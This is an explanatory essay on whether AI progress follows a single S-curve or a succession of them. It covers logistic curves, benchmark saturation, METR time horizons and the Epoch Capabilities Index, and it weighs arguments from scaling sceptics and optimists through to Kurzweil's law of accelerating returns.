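# Whether AI progress follows one S-curve or a series of them, and what could start a new one

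## What an S-curve is and how AI progress is measured

An S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Bacteria in a dish grow this way, multiplying freely until food and space run short. AI forecasters use the same curve to describe progress in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but they disagree about where on the curve those systems are now. Some think progress follows one curve and is close to its ceiling. Others think the ceiling is still far off, and a third group thinks language models are the latest in a series of curves, each started by a new technique.

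Forecasters all look at much the same record of the past few years. It shows how fast AI has been improving but little about where the improvement will stop, so each forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve the forecaster assumes. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, cites an example from the AI Futures group's forecasting model. Changing a single parameter, which sets how sharply growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating that parameter. A government planning rules for AI, or a company borrowing to build data centres, would act very differently if it expected an automated coder in 2028 rather than 2050.

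### The logistic curve and the envelope

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the level at time t, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. t0 is the date of the inflection point, when growth is fastest and the curve is at half of L. k is the steepness. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k, so doubling k halves that time.

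Long before t0, the term exp(−k(t − t0)) is so large that the 1 beside it makes almost no difference. Without the 1, the formula becomes L × exp(k(t − t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below this exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%, and ordinary measurement error easily hides gaps of that size.

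Early data do not reveal the ceiling either. Multiplying L by ten and moving t0 later by 3.3 doubling times leaves the early part of the curve where it was. The table shows three quantities that begin at almost the same level and grow at almost the same pace.

| Doubling times elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8 |
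| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

The columns differ by less than a tenth after three doublings and by a factor of eleven after ten. METR's regularly updated page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, likewise warns that when a logistic curve is fitted to its left side alone, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

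When one technique levels off, another that began later may climb to a higher ceiling. The envelope is the line that traces the best result at each date across all techniques. If new techniques arrive at regular intervals and each raises the ceiling tenfold, the envelope is roughly exponential, even though each technique's own curve flattens. If each raises the ceiling by the same fixed amount, the envelope is roughly a straight line, and if the increases shrink each time, the envelope is itself an S-curve. A slowdown in one technique is therefore not enough to show whether progress will slow in the long run, which also depends on whether a successor exists and how high it can go.

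### What counts as a paradigm

The number of curves depends on what counts as a new technique. A paradigm is a way of building AI systems, defined by what developers train, what they train it on, and what they scale up. A paradigm shift replaces at least one of these. Scaling means adding computing power, data or model size while keeping broadly the same method.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the main advances that led to current AI models. The first is the neural network, which dates from the 1950s and consists of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, change during training. The multi-layer perceptron of 1967 arranged these units in layers. Modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, made networks with many layers practical by training them on large data sets with fast chips. The transformer, introduced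 in 2017, is a network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, and today's large language models are based on it. Chatbots trained on human ratings of their answers followed in 2022, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, followed in 2024.

That makes six steps, but the count depends on what qualifies as a shift. The change of 2022 qualifies under the definition above because human judgements became part of what models learn from, and the change of 2024 does because developers began to scale up the work a model does on each question. Someone who cares only about network design would count neither and see a single paradigm since 2017, while a definition that includes every neural network would give one paradigm since the 1950s.

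To address this, the essay treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks how far back the most recent common ancestor of today's chatbots and a future human-level AI would be. According to the essay, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of language models, expects that ancestor to be deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. The disagreement over whether there is one curve or several is therefore partly about definitions, and becomes a question of fact once a forecaster names the component that has to change.

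### How developers train language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each next piece of text in a huge body of writing and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. It gains most of its command of language, facts and programming at this stage. Developers scale pretraining by using larger models, more text and more computing power.

The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Recent systems learn this way mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by comparing groups of its outputs against predefined rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits this method with removing the need for labelled data.

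Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a question, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning. It doesn't change the model's weights. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that developers get the best results by combining it with better training. The two are closely tied because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that adopting such chains has probably sped up progress in general capabilities.

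Each of these three kinds of scaling can have diminishing returns, and so its own S-curve. Test-time compute also complicates measurement, because the same model scores higher when its user spends more. METR (2026) reports that many results show roughly log-linear returns, so each doubling of spending adds about the same number of points. METR argues that if the returns never flatten, a score at one fixed level of spending is an unsatisfactory measure, and the return on additional spending may describe a model better.

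### Benchmarks produce an S-shape by construction

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the usual score is the share of them that a model solves. The score is near zero while the model's ability is far below the difficulty of the tasks. It climbs as ability passes through the tasks' range of difficulty, then flattens near 100% once few tasks remain unsolved. The graph is therefore S-shaped even if ability itself grows at a constant rate or accelerates.

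ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Scores on it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, with the later figure coming from OpenAI's own table of results. If ability had risen at a steady rate over those sixteen months, and the score were a logistic function of ability, the score would have gained about 10 points in the first four months and about 38 in the four months around the halfway mark. Four more months at the same rate after September 2026 would add only 4 points. A graph of the scores would show progress speeding up and then nearly stopping, even though ability rose at the same rate throughout.

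The pattern is common because AI systems now quickly approach the maximum score on tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, the best systems rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, according to the Stanford report. The effective ceiling can also be below a perfect score, since some benchmarks contain faulty questions. The same report cites a review of nine widely used tests, which found that 2% to 42% of the questions were invalid, depending on the test.

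The bottom of the scale hides differences too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. A benchmark's designer largely controls how steep the S-curve is, because scores rise from floor to ceiling more abruptly when the questions are similar in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand such questions register small changes in ability, but only within a narrow band, while a thousand questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide band with more noise at each point.

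### The time horizon

Two widely used measures have no fixed upper limit. One is METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current version, which has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. When it has no successful time for a task, it estimates the length, as it does for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

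Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the chance of success, p, with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log m))

Here σ is a logistic function with a ceiling of 1, m is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted value h is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length h makes the bracket zero and the chance of success one half. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same fit as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. The logistic curve shows how one model's chance of success changes with task length. Progress over time appears only when METR plots h for successive models against their release dates, and h could keep rising as long as there are longer tasks to test.

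In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, or that it succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. On an earlier version of the task suite, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary greatly with the type of task. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on its software tasks.

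In practice, the test suite limits the horizons METR can measure, because it contains no task longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026 METR has marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Near that threshold, the choice of statistical method starts to affect the result. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

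### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes a different route and stitches many capped benchmarks into one uncapped scale. Epoch AI currently uses 41 of them. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts every score from them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a middling one have both been tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling model and a new one on a hard benchmark, the fit can place all three on one scale. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. As models approach the maximum score on existing benchmarks, harder ones replace them and extend the scale upwards. The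 top of the scale is uncertain because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard those are.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using one easy benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.6. Epoch rescaled the numbers for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Scores on the underlying tests make this 20-point difference clearer. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 7% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 1% of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 solves 87% and 25%.

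A single number also hides how a model's ability varies across types of task. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the scale into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests, and finds that how models compare with humans differs quite a lot across the four.

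### Why no scale gives equal steps of ability

The two measures rank models similarly but show progress very differently. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The frontier had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so the same progress appears as a straight line on a graph of capability and as more than sevenfold annual growth on a graph of the horizon.

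Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither picture can be called the true one. Saying that progress is speeding up or levelling off requires a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. On the Epoch index, the size of a step depends on the choice of σ. With the logistic function, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as twice as much improvement as a rise from 27% to 50% on every benchmark, after adjusting for the benchmark's slope. Nobody has shown that this matches any real quantity of skill. Ho and colleagues got an equally good fit when they replaced the logistic with a clipped straight line, so the data do not determine which function is right.

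Lewis argues against using the time horizon to measure AI ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more ability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them, not because the models' ability grows exponentially. A doctoral student in mathematics can do in minutes what would take a novice weeks of study, but few would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics.

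Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may be a fair measure of usefulness even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, distrusts the shape of most benchmark curves but considers time horizons one of the more natural units. These points support the time horizon as a measure of hours, but not as a measure of ability, and METR itself cautions that its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

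The choice of scale affects whether progress looks like an S-curve. The logistic formula can be rearranged as ln(f / (L − f)) = k(t − t0), whose right-hand side is a straight line. Stretching the axis enough near the ceiling makes any S-curve straight, which is how the Epoch index turns many S-shaped benchmark records into steady growth. Changing the axis can also move an inflection point or remove it.

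Stretching the scale in this way does not change the order of the models. If ability stopped rising, new models would stop beating old ones even on tests where both still had plenty left to solve, and this would show on any scale. A partial slowdown is harder to establish, because a curve that bends downwards on one reasonable scale can be straight on another.

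## The case that current methods are nearing their ceiling

People who think current methods are close to a ceiling usually point to inputs that are running short, or to ways of learning that come easily to people but that language models lack, rather than to the shape of a benchmark curve. The more pessimistic version is that scaling will run out and nothing guarantees a replacement. Gary Marcus has argued along these lines for years. Yann LeCun, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton also think that scaling language models will not be enough, but they expect researchers to find something better.

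### Three different claims

The slogan that "scaling is hitting a wall" can mean three things. It can mean that returns are diminishing, so each extra dollar spent on computing power or data improves models less than the one before. It can mean that capability is flattening, so new models are hardly better than old ones. Or it can mean that the approach, however far developers scale it, cannot reach human-level generality, which is competence across roughly the whole range of tasks people can do.

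Diminishing returns are the least controversial, since they follow from the scaling laws that developers themselves rely on. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into training it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe a weak form of the scaling hypothesis in which error falls as a power law of computing power:

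error = A × C^(−a)

C is the computing power, and A and a are constants. Suppose a is 0.1 and the error starts at 100. Ten times the computing power brings the error down to 79, a hundred times to 63, and a thousand times to 50. The first tenfold increase removes 21 points and the third only 13, so returns diminish from the start. But if computing power grows exponentially, the error keeps falling by the same percentage every year. Under this formula, the pace drops only when developers can no longer keep multiplying their computing power.

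Outsiders have had little direct evidence on this point because the large companies rarely publish their training errors. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI shared how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error. It is, in effect, the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among.

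Falling error is not the same as growing ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also describe a strong form of the hypothesis, in which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error rates fall. They consider the weak form testable but the strong form untestable, because the strong form makes no exact predictions about which abilities will appear or when. The sceptic's opposite claim, that some abilities will never appear, is untestable for the same reason unless the sceptic names the ability and a date.

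The evidence of late 2026 weighs most heavily against the claim that capability is flattening. The first finding listed in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. In late November, Zvi reported in his newsletter that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. Anthropic had by then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because proofs can be checked this way, and the same newsletter describes AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing. Capability could therefore plateau in some kinds of work while advancing rapidly in others.

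None of this settles whether the approach can reach human-level generality. A system can improve quickly for years and then level off below what people can do, and it is hard to predict from a logistic curve where that will happen.

### Marcus's case against relying on scale

In a 2022 post, Marcus gave several reasons why scaling might fail. He cited a proof about how much data scaling would require, and warned of "real trouble in Scaling City" if it was even close to correct, though he conceded that it made too many assumptions to be treated as certain. He also suspected that the world might not have enough computing power for what he called scaling maximalism. According to a manuscript he was helping to write, scaling up to master Big Bench, a large collection of language tests, would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States consumed in 2022.

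Big Bench has since become too easy for models that use far less power than that. This counts against the estimate, but less clearly against Marcus. The estimate was about scale, and the later models also had better training methods, so someone who thinks scale alone is not enough could cite the same history in support.

Marcus also argued that "some important tasks might simply not scale". He pointed to research by Ruis and colleagues on pragmatic implication, which is meaning that a listener has to infer. For example, if someone asks whether you are coming to dinner and you reply that you have an early flight, you mean no. Chatbots have become much better at such inferences since 2022. The usual difficulty with claiming that a particular task is out of reach is that the claim can be tested and may turn out to be wrong. Marcus's broader view, that deep learning has to be combined with something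 else, doesn't depend on this example.

### The AI100 panel on data and cost

The most prominent recent statement of the argument about inputs is *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-person panel for this report, and its members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

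*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the AI100 panel's takeaways. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but writes that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports two reasons for this: developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and the computing power for frontier models costs too much.

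The AI Index supports the panel on the shortage of data. In it, Stanford HAI found that synthetic data, which models could write to ease the shortage, was still not replacing real data in pretraining. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way," because its economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. If investors lose patience, spending on larger models could level off even while the scaling laws still hold.

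The headline of Constantin's article makes a stronger claim than the panel does. The panel expects the next phase of progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Developers can scale test-time compute too, so the panel is partly describing a change in what they scale up. It also does not think that capability has flattened. In its last takeaway, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says the next five should be just as surprising if that pace is sustained. But it gives no assurance that better algorithms and longer reasoning will make up for what pretraining can no longer deliver.

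The two Stanford reports of 2026 are therefore compatible, because the AI Index measures what models can do, while the AI100 panel's warning is about how much developers will have to spend, and what they will have to find, to improve them further.

### Hooker on smaller models

Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs and former research scientist at Google DeepMind (MBI Deep Dives, *Scaling Law Skepticism*), had already asked in 2024 whether bigger is always better. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* examined rules that single out AI models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Such rules assume that more computing power reliably makes a model more capable or riskier, and she traced that assumption to a decades-old debate in computer science.

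Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. The main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026) summarises her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and found a systematic trend in the same direction.

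OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

These comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability across models of different dates, but they are weaker evidence that extra size has stopped helping. The larger models in Hooker's pairs are older, so each pair mixes the effect of size with the effect of better methods. A cleaner test would compare a small and a large model built at the same time with the same methods. Training compute also depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, and recent small models were trained on far more text per parameter than the large models of 2022. If better methods work at every size, developers can use them to save money or to build better large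 models. They seem to be building better large models too, since training compute has continued to rise.

According to Dubach, scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining error, not how well a model will do on the tasks people care about. That weakens the case for ever larger training runs, because the people who pay for them want useful abilities rather than low error. It also weakens any forecast of a plateau in ability that is based on error falling more slowly.

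### Researchers who expect a successor

Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The news site Transformer quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, but LeCun wants systems that predict the consequences of actions in a more abstract form, and his start-up, AMI Labs, is trying to build them. Because he objects to what language models learn to do, his argument would hold even if returns to scaling were not diminishing.

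Sutskever is a more surprising member of the group, because his work on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, helped persuade the field that large networks trained on a lot of data would beat more traditional methods. He now divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Because the scale is already so big, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He dated these periods differently in an earlier remark to Reuters, calling the 2010s the age of scaling and saying that an "age of wonder and discovery" had already begun. *Is AI progress slowing down?* cites that remark as a sign of how far industry opinion had moved, but argues that it is premature to declare model scaling dead.

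Sutskever told Reuters in the same interview that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", so he still thinks scale matters. But he thinks the methods of the past few years are no longer enough, and that the next gains depend on ideas that nobody can produce on schedule.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models are a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people write and do not learn from the results of their own actions. Supporters of language models often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a prediction of the models' success. The essay argued that general methods that make use of computing power usually beat attempts to build human thinking into a machine. Sutton thinks a system that learns from experience could make better use of computing power, since it would not depend on a stock of human text.

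LeCun blames the architecture, while Sutton blames the training method. If LeCun is right, further progress would require a new kind of network, whereas Sutton's criticism might be met by training the transformer differently.

They agree that people learn from far less experience than machines do. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 100,000 times as far on real roads alone. The comparison slightly overstates the human advantage, because a teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving before the first lesson. Waymo's system isn't a language model, so next-word prediction can't explain why it needs so much data. Language models have the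 further problem that their weights stay fixed after training, so whatever they work out on one job does not change them for the next.

The gap in learning efficiency doesn't show that scaling must stop short of human-level AI, because an inefficient method can still get there if developers can supply the extra resources it needs. The Transformer article concedes that there is "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon, and that language models might reach general intelligence before any alternative is ready.

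### How many researchers agree

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in 2025. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

A clear majority of respondents held this view; if they were a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But they may have interpreted the question differently. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, or it could include the reasoning models that had appeared a few months earlier. AGI has no agreed definition, and someone with a demanding one would be more likely to answer "unlikely". The result concerns only whether current approaches can reach human-level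 generality, so a respondent could give the majority answer and still expect a decade of rapid progress. The survey also predates the advances of 2026.

### Who holds which claim

The table sets the speakers against the three claims. A dash marks a claim on which the speaker's argument does not depend.

| Speaker | Returns to scaling are diminishing | Capability is flattening | The approach cannot reach human-level generality |
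|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes, as data and computing power run short | Possibly, on some tasks | Yes, without a further component |
| AI100 panel | Yes | No | – |
| Hooker | Yes, for model size and training compute | No, small models keep improving | – |
| LeCun | – | – | Yes |
| Sutskever | Yes | – | Yes, without new research |
| Sutton | – | – | Yes |

Only Marcus comes close to saying that capability is flattening, which is what most people would take "hitting a wall" to mean. Rapid progress on benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence against this group's views than it might seem. It would count heavily against LeCun and Sutton only if it included the abilities they think are missing, such as learning from new experience during use.

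The remarks by LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton quoted here, and Sutskever's well-known change of mind about scaling, all predate the models of September 2026, so they can't be read as verdicts on those models. The AI100 report appeared two months after the models did, and Hooker, as a member of the panel, put her name to its warning about data and cost.

The panel has also had to account for past underestimates of AI progress. Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford on 18 November. According to the announcement of his talk, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), he would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and discuss why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

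## The case that progress will continue

People who expect AI to keep improving give two reasons. Some think current methods will match the best human experts before they level off. Others think every method levels off but expect a new one to take over each time. This second view could hold even if LeCun and Sutton are right about language models, but it depends on methods that nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

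### Amodei's case for current methods

Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* is a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The title is Amodei's phrase. The "end" is the point at which AI models become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", not a slowdown in progress. He compares the models to a student who has gone from school to university and on to doctoral and professional work.

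His reasoning goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors, including computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that stays useful however far developers scale it up. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning is another. On this view, reinforcement learning gave developers a second way to turn the same inputs into ability, rather than rescuing a failing method.

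Amodei says that pretraining still brings gains, and that scores on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rise log-linearly with training. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more training. Patel objected that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Companies have published some log-linear results for mathematics contests, but for the wider range of tasks outsiders mostly have to take Amodei's word.

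Much valuable work, though, has no answer that a program can check. Amodei responds by comparing reinforcement learning to the training of the first GPT models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and had broader ability. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden models' abilities in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, and he says skills already carry over to work that is hard to check.

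He puts the chance of reaching his country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. About half of the remaining 10% covers upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and the other half covers the possibility that AI's skills never fully carry over to tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also has a hunch, at about 50/50, that it will take only one to three years.

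Amodei's record gives some reason to take his forecasts seriously. Patel recalled that in an interview three years earlier, Amodei had predicted models that would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks he was right. But Patel had assumed that such a model would also automate much of white-collar work, and it had not, which shows that a forecast about ability can come true without the consequences people expect.

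Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that another year or two of the scaling laws would probably be enough to produce his country of geniuses. He says these laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" and have over a decade of evidence behind them. That is a stronger claim than the power law for prediction error, which does not predict what a model will be able to do. His forecast is testable, since it will have failed if the scaling laws hold until the middle of 2028 and nothing like the country of geniuses exists.

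Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion but has less confidence in pretraining, which he expected to run into diminishing returns in 2025. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* summarises his view that AGI rests on transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, all of which developers already have. He and the AI100 panel could therefore agree about pretraining and still disagree about whether AI needs another breakthrough.

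### How much the AI Index shows

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* finds that AI capability "is not plateauing". As evidence, it cites models that match or beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, and a jump in SWE-bench Verified scores within a year. Elsewhere, it reports that success on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from 12% to about 66%. Some of the other evidence it gives for the finding has little to do with capability. For example, the share of organisations that use AI could keep rising for years after the models stopped improving.

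These results are good evidence that capability did not stall in 2025, but weaker evidence that it "is accelerating". Showing acceleration requires comparing at least two periods on a scale with equal steps. A single year's rise in a percentage score covers only one period, and percentage points are not equal steps in capability. The rise on OSWorld also came largely in the middle of the scale, where a given improvement in capability raises the score most.

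Progress was also uneven. The best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, and robots succeeded at 12% of household tasks. Sceptics and optimists can disagree about whether these results are signs of something missing or room for improvement.

The record for 2027 may be harder to interpret because some developers now want to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks one cause of the speed-up may be that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

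Amodei promised in a second essay that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström, who wants development to stop, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If progress flattens after delays like these, it may be partly because companies held back, and that part of the slowdown would not be evidence about where the ceiling is.

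### Schulman's repeating cycle

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers to imagine that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. One was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on human ratings that produced ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Even for this scenario, he described continued improvement rather than a plateau. He said people still have many advantages over models, and each new model catches up on some of them. Users are amazed at first and take the new model for AGI, but after a month or so it starts to seem dumb. Schulman suggested that progress could take longer because this cycle may repeat more times than people expect.

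Progress continues in this scenario, but it doesn't explode, because the weakest skills limit the rest. A model may write far more code than a person, but if it has poor judgement or can't check its own work, its user does not become a hundred times more productive. Beren Millidge, another of the three, thought the most likely obstacle was that models might master whatever people put into a benchmark but still fail to generalise to the real world. He considers this unlikely because he already sees skills generalise from reinforcement learning. Amodei gives the same possibility a chance of about 5%.

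Patel used the quotation "We're nowhere near the ceiling" as the heading for the discussion. Schulman's account is compatible with that but doesn't establish it, because models that catch up on a few human skills with each release could be far below a ceiling or fairly close to one. The third researcher, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, asked how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Nobody can measure that distance yet. If it is large, there is plenty of room for a better method even if the current one levels off.

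### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known argument that better methods will keep arriving. He claims that each paradigm, such as shrinking transistors to make faster computers, follows an S-curve. In his view, when one paradigm nears its limits, people find another, so the technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

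Kurzweil's main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he counts as the fifth paradigm of computing. He predicted that it would end by 2019 and that computing would keep improving without it. By analogy, language models would be one stage in the growth of AI, and their limits would not be the limits of AI. But he could plot 49 machines from across the twentieth century on one graph because all of them can be measured in calculations per second per thousand dollars. AI has no such agreed unit, so nobody can draw an equally convincing long curve for it.

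Kurzweil expects successors to keep coming because each generation of technology supplies the tools to build the next. He turns this into a simple model:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

V is the computing power a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C1 and C2 are constants. More knowledge leads to better computers, which speed up the growth of knowledge. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W, so W grows exponentially because its growth rate is proportional to its size. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the exponential growth rate rise over time.

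The model doesn't explain why a new paradigm should arrive when the old one reaches its limit, because it contains no separate paradigms and no limits. Kurzweil's conclusion depends on leaving limits out. Multiplying the right side of the second equation by (1 − W/L), which makes knowledge harder to add as it nears a limit L, produces a logistic curve.

Critics often compare technological progress to the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. He argues that technology instead depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which are relatively unbounded, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not matter this century. This argument is more persuasive for ideas than for the chips and electricity needed to test them.

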